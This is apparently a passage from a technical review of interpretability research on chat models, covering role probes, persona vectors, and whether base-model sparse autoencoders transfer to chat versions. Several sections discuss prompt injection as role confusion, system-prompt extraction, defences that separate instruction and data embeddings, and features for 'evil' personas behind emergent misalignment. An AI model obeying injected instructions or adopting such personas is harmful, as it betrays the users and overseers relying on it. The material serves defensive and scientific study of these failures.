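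The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation where the assistant answered a number puzzle incorrectly, the strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the turn features as the better description 77 per cent of the time. However, turn features scored 74 per cent at picking out one turn from a set of ten, compared with 95 per cent for per-token features. These results are about the content of a turn and don't show that the model keeps a feature for the speaker's role active throughout it.

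Language models can represent some information relative to the current turn rather than to a fixed role. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing people. They trained probes to recover each person's main trait from the activations at the full stops. One set of directions held the trait of the person currently being described, and a different set held the trait of the previous person. The same two sets applied whether the user or the assistant was speaking. A feature along the first set would therefore mean "described in this turn". The experiment tested traits, not roles, so a separate role feature could still exist.

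In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply, and found that these readings predicted the readings on the reply itself. The directions track the emotion relevant to the current token and don't keep a lasting record of any character's state, including the assistant's, though the model can still use earlier tokens through attention. According to *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, an essay about this work, the model has separate representations for the present speaker and the other speaker, which also appeared when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names.

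### The same words with different markers

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to predict a token's role from its activation. They took 250 passages of web text and put each one inside the template tokens for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool (the output of software that the model has called). The resulting set of about 1,250 sequences had the same words in every role, so the probes couldn't succeed just by recognizing questions and answers, as they could if trained on real conversations.

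At each layer they trained a linear classifier, which turns an activation $x_t$ into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid x_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot x_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot x_t + b_{r'})}$$

The probes did not use activations on the template tokens, so they could only detect the marker from its traces on the words that follow it. The experiment also controlled for position by adding filler of varying length to the reasoning and matching filler before the other roles, because in many templates the reasoning comes before the final answer and pushes it further along the string.

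Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it had high accuracy on web text held out from training and also recognized roles in real conversations. They give no number for the web-text accuracy. Passing the web-text test means that the marker alone changes the activations on the words. In a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average probability that the middle-layer probe assigned to the reasoning role was 85 per cent on the model's reasoning, 3 per cent on the user's words and 5 per cent on the assistant's final answers. This pattern could come from one lasting feature or from several features that are each active on some of the words.

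### Writing style and position

The researchers then removed all the markers from the gardening conversation, and the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user turn, it scored 85 per cent for the reasoning role and only 2 per cent for the user role.

They repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models, comparing conversations with correct markers to the same conversations placed entirely inside a tool message. The table shows the average probability of the original role, as a percentage.

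| Model | User's words, correct markers | User's words, tool markers | Assistant's words, correct markers | Assistant's words, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

Changing the markers lowers the probability by only 2 to 12 points, so the probes mostly respond to the writing. But near 100 per cent, a small drop in probability can be a large change in the odds. For the user's words, the odds fall from about 330:1 to about 7:1 in gpt-oss-20b, and only from about 7.5:1 to 5.8:1 in gpt-oss-120b. These are rough odds calculated from averages, but they suggest that the marker's effect differs a lot between models.

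Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing. Their probes support a weaker claim, because a linear probe measures one projection of the activation, and two different features can both raise it. They acknowledge in a footnote that the features are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections". An SAE could still find one feature for the marker and another for the style.

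Some of the style cues are very small. Rewriting the clipped sentences of imitation reasoning as normal prose lowered its average reasoning probability from 79 per cent to 42 per cent, and replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65 per cent. One cue comes from the template. Reasoning in gpt-oss-20b starts straight after a special token, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Only the version without a space strongly raises the reasoning probability.

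For the system role, position matters more than the marker. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly marked, 100 tokens into the string. The prompt had a system probability of about 5 per cent, while unmarked text at the start of the string had one close to 100 per cent. They tested this only in gpt-oss-20b.

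*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar pattern in behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey the system prompt and treat the user's message as data. The model learned to obey certain kinds of task wherever they appeared, and its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user content. Extra training examples reduced this problem, but the model then gave priority to whatever came first. When the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction, success on one test fell from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent.

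Inserting empty tokens, such as line breaks, also made the model gradually stop treating the system prompt as an instruction, so the meaning of those sentences wasn't the only cause. Raising the position numbers of the main instruction without changing the text had the same effect. On one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, training with a gap in position numbers between the system and user turns raised the model's success at resisting from 33 to 62 per cent. Training the embeddings of the delimiters raised it only to 35 per cent.

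Role probes can predict what models do to some extent. Ye and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, and used the ratio of the probe's system probability to its user probability to predict which instruction the model would follow. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.52 for shuffled labels. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

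Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to look for instructions hidden in documents. In Qwen3.6, the system-role score separated hidden instructions from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.82 when the model followed the instructions and 0.63 when it did not. In Gemma 4, the difference was small (0.80 and 0.76). They warn that such results can depend strongly on the prompt template.

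### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

A chat template marks a role with a few tokens, and attention has to carry that information to the words. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built it into every word's embedding instead. The software that assembles the prompt states which tokens are instructions and which are data. Instructions keep their normal embeddings. For data, the method splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

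$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The same word therefore has two embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other, and the model has no extra weights to learn.

The researchers fine-tuned base models with rotated embeddings and compared them with standard models fine-tuned on the same data. The standard models were given special tokens around the instructions and the data, and a written explanation of which was which. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used linear probes to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in prompts designed to rule out simple word cues. In the standard model, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With rotated embeddings, accuracy was 100 per cent at the embedding layer and stayed the highest of all the models tested in later layers.

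The method encodes the role in the embeddings, so a perfect score at that layer is expected and doesn't guarantee that the role persists in later layers. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data, also scored 100 per cent at the embedding layer, but in later layers its score fell to about that of the standard model.

Zverev and colleagues also found a direction that is active on instructions. In the standard model, it was wrongly active on 12 per cent of data tokens and on 39 per cent of the tokens in instructions hidden in the data. With rotated embeddings, these figures fell to 5 and 15 per cent. When they gave the hidden instructions normal embeddings without changing the words, the model obeyed them almost twice as often. A role signal on the words can therefore affect behaviour, although the signal from an ordinary marker may be much weaker.

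### Contrasting system prompts

Most work on system prompts compares prompts that ask for different characters. Runjin Chen and others introduced a common method in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) defines the vector for trait $t$ at layer $l$ as

$$v_{t,l} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_l(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_l(x)$$

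$D_t^+$ holds replies that show the trait and $D_t^-$ holds replies that don't, with a system prompt used to elicit each kind. $h_l(x)$ is the mean activation over the tokens of reply $x$, so the measurement comes after the template tokens that cue the reply. *Persona Matters* (2026) also computes vectors from the average activation over the prompt and from the activation at the last prompt token, but uses the reply average in its experiments.

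Measuring on the replies has a drawback, because the two sets contain different words. The model would represent the wording of a hostile reply differently even without a system prompt. Researchers could avoid this by giving the model the same reply under both system prompts and comparing the activations on it.

The persona vector method doesn't need a chat template. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts it to base models by replacing the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and having the model continue a text that begins "If Alex".

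Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They combined five system prompts per role with 240 questions, kept the replies in which the model took on the role, and averaged the activations over all the reply tokens to get a vector $r_i$ for each role. They defined the Assistant axis as

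$$a_l = \bar{h}_l^{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{i,l}$$

where $\bar{h}_l^{\text{default}}$ is the mean over replies in the model's normal character and $N$ is the number of vectors for roles that the model fully adopted.

They also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the role vectors differ most. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the Assistant axis was above 0.71 in every model. Roles had similar positions along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between each pair. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. Together, all the persona directions explained between 19 and 34 per cent of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies.

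Lu and colleagues then ran the chat model's replies through the Gemma base model and found nearly identical main directions. They suggest that the base model already has these directions from pretraining. But both models processed the same replies, so the match may partly reflect each role's writing style.

### Is it the system prompt or just more text?

Adding a system prompt also adds template tokens, makes the context longer and moves the user's message to later positions. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that position alone can change how a model treats an instruction. Comparing features with and without a system prompt therefore can't show that the prompt's content caused a change.

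The control is a series of system prompts that add one thing at a time.

| System turn | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Empty | Template tokens |
| Unrelated text of a fixed length | More text and later positions |
| Neutral instruction of the same length | An instruction to the assistant |
| Persona instruction of the same length | The persona |

The difference between the last two rows estimates the effect of the persona. Also testing the persona instruction in the user's turn would show how much the system role matters. Researchers also need to check that the first row doesn't contain a default system message like Qwen2.5's.

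Existing studies contain parts of this design. For their default character, Lu and colleagues asked each question four times with a neutral system prompt, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with none. Most of the default replies had a system prompt, so its presence can't explain much of the Assistant axis, but differences in length could still contribute. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a neutral prompt to the usual positive and negative ones. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts with five levels of each trait and found that persona scores rose linearly with the level. The presence of a system prompt can't explain this rise, because all five levels had one, though stronger prompts may also be longer.

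Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes an example with system prompts of similar length. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the square root of 27 correctly with no system prompt and when told in the system prompt that it was a graduate student. When told it was a preschool student, it answered that it didn't know. The researchers traced this to features for children speaking and for role-playing as a child, which increased the activity of a feature for "I don't know". Strengthening one of the child features made the model say it was five years old when asked its age. A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributed, but it was active with the graduate student prompt too. Without that comparison, it could have looked like part of the preschool persona. The example covers only one question, but it shows how a matched control can separate features for a persona from features for the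 question.

### Misaligned personas at the last template token

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character without a system prompt. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To find the features involved, Arditi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. Arditi then ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same medical questions and recorded the activations at the last template token, just before the reply.

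For each layer, it took the difference between the two mean activations and compared this with the direction $W_{d,i}$ of every feature in an SAE for the original model:

$$\delta_l = \bar{x}_l^{\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{x}_l^{\text{original}}, \qquad s_i = \cos(\delta_l, W_{d,i})$$

From the 200 highest-scoring features in one layer, the study picked ten that seemed related to misalignment. In Llama, these included features for an "evil" persona, psychological manipulation and doing the opposite of what is normal. Their cosines were low, at 0.08 to 0.13, but still above the roughly 0.07 expected for the best of 131,072 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

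Removing the ten features from that layer made misaligned answers much less common, and the answers stayed coherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so other features or layers also contribute. When Arditi repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, all ten Llama features were among the top 200 each time. For Qwen, five of the ten were in the top 200 each time, and nine were in it at least twice.

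Measuring at the last template token prevents differences in wording from affecting the result, because the two models receive identical text up to and including that token. It also captures the point where the model predicts the first word of its reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

However, this position favours features for what the model is about to say. One of the ten Llama features fires on the opening quotation mark before a discriminatory quotation, and according to the study, the choice of position probably explains why it found this kind of feature. The method can miss features that are active only on the user's words, such as one for a changed judgement of the request, and features that appear later in a long reply. To find those, researchers could also compare the models at the last word of the question and on the same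 fixed reply.

Many of the misalignment features also became stronger in models trained on good medical advice, though usually by less, so part of the increase seems to come from fine-tuning in general. Changing the position wouldn't remove that part, but comparing the bad-advice model directly with the good-advice model would remove much of it.

A similar study of GPT-4o by OpenAI averaged feature strengths over the whole prompt and also found features for sarcasm and harmful personas. Since two different ways of measuring led to similar features, the choice of position probably didn't create them. Among other differences, Arditi trained SAEs on the chat models, while OpenAI used an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model and pretraining text. OpenAI's results therefore depend on that SAE still working after chat tuning.

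## Does a dictionary trained on a base model work on its chat version?

At middle layers, a base model's dictionary usually reconstructs the chat model's activations somewhat worse than a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. Researchers often accept this to avoid training a new one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025), a study of harmful personas in GPT-4o, reused a base model's dictionary of 2.1 million features. However, reuse has failed completely for at least one pair of models. It also works badly on a small group of tokens with very large activations, mainly beginning-of-sequence tokens and newlines.

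### Early tests on three pairs of models

In July 2024, four researchers trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained each SAE on residual stream activations from one middle layer as the model processed the Pile, a large collection of text from the web, books and other sources. They then ran each SAE on both models of its pair. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on the same kind of text, where explained variance is 1 minus the FVU.

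| Dictionary | Model | Active features per token | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the dictionary trained on the base model did almost as well on loss as the one trained on the chat model. But it explained 8.3 percentage points less of the variance, even though it used 25 more features per token.

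The chat dictionary did much worse on the base model. This counts against the idea that tuning only adds features to those of the base model, because a chat dictionary would then contain nearly all the base model's features. But the asymmetry may be specific to Mistral. In Qwen, using the chat dictionary on the base model lowered explained variance by only 4.5 points, while using the base dictionary on the chat model lowered it by 16.9. The researchers trained only one dictionary per model, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

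### Why loss recovered makes transfer look better

The chat model's loss was 1.70 without a dictionary, 1.80 with the base dictionary, 1.78 with the chat dictionary and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. The loss recovered by the base dictionary and by the chat dictionary is therefore

$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} \approx 98.8\%, \qquad \frac{10.37 - 1.78}{10.37 - 1.70} \approx 99.1\%$$

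The two scores are nearly equal, but the base dictionary raised the loss 25 per cent more than the chat dictionary did and left 27 per cent more of the variance unexplained.

The scores are so close because the denominator is large. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and guessing among them at random gives a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37. Zeroing the activations therefore reduces the model to random guessing. A dictionary could raise the loss by 0.87 and still recover 90 per cent of the loss, even though the model would then give the correct next token, on geometric average, less than half the probability it did before.

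The researchers also tested the dictionaries on about 50 instructions and the chat model's replies to them. On the replies, the base dictionary raised Mistral's loss from 0.16 to 0.49, but it still recovered 97.4 per cent of the loss. The chat dictionary, which was also trained on the Pile, raised the loss almost as much, to 0.46, so most of the increase can't come from using the wrong model's dictionary.

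Even the raw increase in loss can be a misleading measure of a dictionary's accuracy. On Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary raised the loss on the Pile by 0.24 and the chat dictionary by 0.43, although the base dictionary explained much less of the variance (59.2 per cent compared with 76.1). One possible reason is that the base dictionary removes some of what tuning added. Qwen's base model predicts this kind of text better than its chat model does, so a reconstruction that makes the chat model more like the base model could lower the loss while being less accurate. On the users' instructions, inserting the base dictionary lowered the loss from the untouched chat model's 4.20 to 3.69. Such a dictionary could mislead a researcher studying what tuning changed, because its reconstruction may leave out part of the change.

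### What the main result leaves out

The main comparison excluded tokens whose activation vectors were longer than a threshold set for each model. The excluded tokens made up less than 1 per cent of the tokens in every model.

| Model | Share of tokens excluded | Which tokens they were |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.05% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.17% | 29% beginning-of-sequence, 71% others within the first ten positions |
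| Gemma v1 2B | 0.19% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Gemma v1 2B chat version | 0.19% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19% | 63% beginning-of-sequence, 26% first newlines, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.22% | 53% beginning-of-sequence, 46% newlines |

These tokens look like attention sinks with massive activations. Keeping them in the test reduced the base dictionary's explained variance on Mistral's chat model from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent. On Qwen's chat model it fell from 59.2 to −160 per cent, which is far worse than predicting the mean activation.

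Tuning also seems to change which tokens are outliers. In Qwen's base model they were all beginning-of-sequence tokens, but in the chat model most were other tokens near the start of the text, where a chat template would put role markers and newlines. The counts come from text without a template, so they may underestimate the number of outliers in a templated conversation.

The test on instructions also doesn't show how well a base dictionary works on the template tokens. The researchers replaced activations either on the user's message or on the reply, and they still excluded outliers.

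Only the Gemma v1 2B dictionary failed completely on the chat version. Even without the outliers, it raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and its squared error was about 16 times that of guessing the mean. The researchers attributed this to the weights of the two Gemma models, which differ far more than those of other base and chat pairs.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports a similar contrast for models tuned on particular tasks. A dictionary for Mistral-7B raised the loss by 0.15 on the base model and by 0.16 on MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version tuned on mathematics, though explained variance fell from 68 to 58 per cent. A dictionary for Gemma v1 2B raised the loss by 0.51 on the base model and by 4.21 on a version that developers had tuned twice, first for chat and then on Python code. The average cosine similarity between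 the original and tuned models' activations was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. Researchers can measure this similarity with little compute before reusing a dictionary, but two pairs of models are too few to set a safe threshold.

The next generation of Gemma didn't have the same problem. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used a dictionary from Gemma Scope, Google's published set of SAEs for Gemma 2. On web text, the dictionary raised the loss by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 in the chat version. The two increases differ by only 0.023, but both are large, so the dictionary may already lose much of the detail that tuning changed.

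### Cheap ways to adapt a dictionary

When a base model's dictionary transfers poorly to the chat model, researchers can continue training it on the chat model instead of starting again. The July 2024 study did this for Mistral and used 5 million tokens, while training a dictionary from scratch took 800 million. The table includes the outlier tokens.

| Dictionary used on Mistral-7B-Instruct | Active features per token | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
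|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base, after 5 million more tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat, trained from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The extra training closed most of the gap in explained variance, with fewer active features. For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens raised explained variance from −160 to 74.2 per cent, close to the chat dictionary's 76.2 per cent. The researchers didn't try to repair the Gemma dictionary, which had the worst mismatch.

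The extra training text again came from the Pile, so these results show that a dictionary can adapt to a new checkpoint, but not that it learns features for conversations. The researchers also did not check whether people could still interpret the adapted features. A feature's meaning may have changed during the extra training, so anyone using the adapted dictionary should check the old labels before relying on them.

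Researchers can also adapt the model to the dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted fixed Gemma Scope dictionaries into Gemma 2 models and trained small additional weight matrices in the later layers to restore the predictions the models made without the dictionaries. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55 per cent of the rise in loss that the dictionaries had caused.

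This method has a serious drawback for studying chat tuning. It only trains the later layers to work with the dictionary's imperfect output, so the dictionary still misses just as much of the activations as before. A lower loss after this repair therefore doesn't show whether the dictionary contains the chat model's features, and the researcher is now studying a slightly different model.

### Separating the cost of the text from the cost of the model

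Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, changed the text and the model one at a time. They studied base and chat versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of each model's depth. Every base dictionary had 65,536 features, 100 of them active on each token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chat models.

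| Dictionary | Model | Text | Reported FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | SlimPajama | Starting point |
| Base | Base | Conversations | About 5% higher |
| Base | Chat | Conversations | A further 2 to 3% higher |
| Chat | Chat | Conversations | About 9% better than the base dictionary |

Galichin and colleagues don't say whether these increases are percentage points or relative changes. If the FVU starts at 0.20, increases of 5 and then 2.5 percentage points would bring it to 0.275, so the unexplained variance would grow by more than a third. Relative increases of 5% and then 2.5% would bring it only to about 0.215, a trivial change.

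Percentage points seem more likely, because FVU is a fraction and researchers often describe differences between fractions this way. A gap of about 9 points would also be close to the 8.3 points found earlier for Mistral, whereas the relative difference for Mistral was 27 per cent. But the two studies used different models, dictionaries and text, so the comparison isn't proof.

How much of the decline is attributed to the text and how much to the model also depends on which is changed first. The study has no result for the chat model on SlimPajama, so it shows the effect of tuning only for conversation text. The earlier Mistral experiment changed the model first, which added 7.2 points to the FVU. Moving from the Pile to the chat model's replies then added another 11.2. In both studies, changing the text hurt the dictionary more than changing the model did, but the size of each effect is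 specific to the experiment.

It is unclear how much of the smaller difference, 2 to 3 per cent, comes from the template, because Galichin and colleagues don't specify how they formatted the conversations for the base models. If both models received identical strings, the difference is the effect of tuning. If only the chat models received a template, it also includes the template's effect. The researchers leave out beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens and don't give a separate FVU for role markers or turn delimiters.

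The chat dictionaries used as the upper bound were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base dictionaries. They would probably have done better with equal training, so the real gap may be larger than 9 per cent.

### Why Qwen2.5 shows almost no cost

In the two Qwen2.5 pairs, neither switching to conversations nor switching to the chat model raised the FVU much. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would explain why chat tuning changed their activations so little. Qwen2.5 base models also readily answer questions without a template, which fits this explanation.

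Training the base model on conversations would explain less well why the dictionary performs only slightly worse on conversational text, because the dictionary itself learned only from SlimPajama. For this explanation to work, the base model would also have to represent conversations largely with features that are active on ordinary text too.

The study's token filtering could also contribute to the low FVU. Qwen2.5's tokenizer doesn't add a beginning-of-sequence token, so filtering out those tokens leaves the first token of the string, an ordinary one, in the data. If that token has a massive activation, reconstructing it well could keep the FVU low even if errors on the other tokens rose. Measuring the FVU again without the first few positions would test this.

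Results from the last layer of a newer Qwen model are much worse. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied a published dictionary for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version. At the last prompt token, just before the reply, the dictionary explained only about 50 per cent of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions was 0.72. Without the same measurement on the base model, we can't tell how much of the error comes from tuning. The last prompt token is part of the template, and the dictionary may reconstruct it poorly even in the base model.

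The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat dictionaries in *DLM-Scope*, using the chat version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The two dictionaries had nearly the same effect on the loss at five layers, from near the start to well past the middle. At the deepest layer tested, the base dictionary did clearly worse, especially on the model's own replies. Ordinary chat models work differently, but a similar pattern would make sense in them too, since the last layers prepare the output that tuning directly trains. Galichin and colleagues stopped at about 75 per cent of the depth, so their results don't cover the deepest layers.

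### Similar activations or feature drift?

One of the two main explanations for successful transfer is that tuning hardly changes the activations, so a dictionary that reconstructs the base model's activations can also reconstruct the chat model's. The July 2024 study favoured this explanation.

Galichin and colleagues propose feature drift instead. They suggest that the activations can change considerably but are still made up of the base model's features, which are now active in different contexts or with different strengths. For example, a feature for apologies might be active on polite letters in the base model, and on harmful requests as well in the chat model. The dictionary would still work because it already contains that feature's direction.

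To test this, they ran both models of each pair on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and kept the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across models was 13.0 per cent at the early layers, 17.1 per cent at the middle layers and 12.7 per cent at the late layers. Similar activations could be enough to explain the transfer for the other 83 to 87 per cent, so both explanations may be partly right.

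On the tokens they kept, Galichin and colleagues calculated an Explained Ratio (ER):

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\ \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\ x_{\text{base}}\big)}$$

MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors. The numerator is the error between the reconstruction and the chat activation, and the denominator is the error between the base activation and the chat activation. If the dictionary could reproduce only what the base activation contained, the ratio would be at least 1. The study found values from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base dictionary captured part of what tuning changed.

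However, the exact values depend heavily on the choice of tokens. For two activations of equal length, the squared distance between them is $2(1 - \cos)$ times their squared length. If a dictionary's squared error is always 14 per cent of the squared length, its ER is 1.4 at a cosine of 0.95, 0.7 at 0.9 and 0.35 at 0.8. The dictionary is equally accurate each time, and only the distance in the denominator changes. Keeping only tokens with a cosine below 0.9 therefore selects the cases where a low ER is easiest to get.

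### How much overlap should the active features have?

The second measure, the Intersection Ratio (IR), compares the sets of features that are active in the two models:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between the two models' active features is 1 if both activate the same features on a token and 0 if they have none in common. Galichin and colleagues found values from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, that is about 18 to 67 shared features. Galichin and colleagues interpret this partial overlap as evidence that tuning reassigned existing features.

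Interpreting the IR requires a baseline for how much overlap to expect without reassignment, which the study doesn't give. The overlap expected by chance is far too low to be useful as a baseline. Two random sets of 100 features out of 65,536 would share 0.15 features on average, for an IR of about 0.0008.

An overlap of 1 is also not a realistic maximum, because an SAE that keeps the 100 strongest features can swap one for another when their strengths change only slightly. A moderate change in an activation, whatever its cause, can therefore replace many of its active features. The study covered only tokens where the activations had already diverged, so some reduction in overlap was almost certain.

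An experiment by Kazei gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Kazei left the chat model's weights unchanged and pushed its activations along a refusal direction, strongly enough to change the answers. The overlap with the original active features fell to 0.36, and to 0.26 when the push followed the direction of a single SAE feature. Both values lie within the range that Galichin and colleagues attribute to tuning. The experiment used a different dictionary, layer and positions, so it isn't a proper baseline, but it shows that moving activations along one direction can produce a low IR.

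A better baseline would keep the same base activations and dictionary but replace each chat activation with the base activation plus a random vector, scaled so that its cosine similarity to the base activation matches the chat activation's. If the overlap were then similar to the one between the real models, the IR would add little to the cosine similarity. A clear difference would show something specific about tuning.

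The IR also doesn't show whether a particular feature changes consistently. Following each feature across many tokens gives better evidence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* sampled 1,000 features in each pair of models and correlated each feature's strength in the original model with its strength in the tuned one. The mean correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and its mathematics version. Most features were active on the same tokens as before, so Mistral shows little drift on that text. For Gemma the mean was 0.39, though about 10 per cent of the features still had correlations above 0.8. But the dictionary reconstructed the tuned Gemma so badly that a low correlation may be due more to the dictionary failing than to the feature taking on a different meaning.

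All these measurements used pretraining text without a template, so they describe how tuning changes the way a model processes web pages. Drift could be larger on conversations. Galichin and colleagues' case study of refusal gives one example, in which different base features respond to harmful requests after tuning.

### Nearly identical activations with different features

Activations before and after tuning can have a high cosine similarity even when different features are active. Suppose an activation consists of 10 units along a direction that all tokens share and 2 units along feature A, and tuning replaces the 2 units of feature A with 2 units of feature B. If the three directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity is 100 / 104, or 0.96. A dictionary normally represents the shared part with its constant $b_d$, so only feature A would be active before tuning and only feature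 B afterwards. The cosine similarity between the two lists of feature strengths would be 0.

Chopra (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared the model before and after on 100 held-out examples per task (13 for tool calling). The table shows the cosine similarities at layer 22, the deepest of the three layers tested, with a dictionary of 262,144 features.

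| Fine-tuning task | Activations | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(For the first task, the paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the feature strengths.) Even tool calling, with only 50 training examples, changed the features noticeably. The feature strengths were more similar at layer 7, with scores between 0.874 and 0.949.

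Chopra started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and used dictionaries trained on that version, so these results don't measure the step from base to chat model. They do show that features can change substantially while the activations remain above the limit of 0.9 used by Galichin and colleagues. The 13 to 17 per cent of tokens in their test may therefore underestimate how common such changes are. But Chopra's results could reflect either a change in how the model uses its features or a dictionary that reacts strongly to small differences, so this study needs a baseline of random changes too.

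Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than other kinds of tuning do, because it disturbed 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the method selects a few unusual directions of change at each layer and then takes the ten most affected features for each direction. The counts only show that it selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

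### Do the features still have the same effect?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations poorly and still contain useful directions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change a feature in the chat model and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's meaning.

Farrell and colleagues used the base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B to suppress the chat model's knowledge of hazardous biology. They picked features that were active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to large negative values whenever they activated. The chat model then gave fewer correct answers on a test of this knowledge. When the researchers still intervened wherever these features activated, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features instead, the method worked much less well and raised the loss more. The specific directions learned from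 the base model therefore still mattered after tuning.

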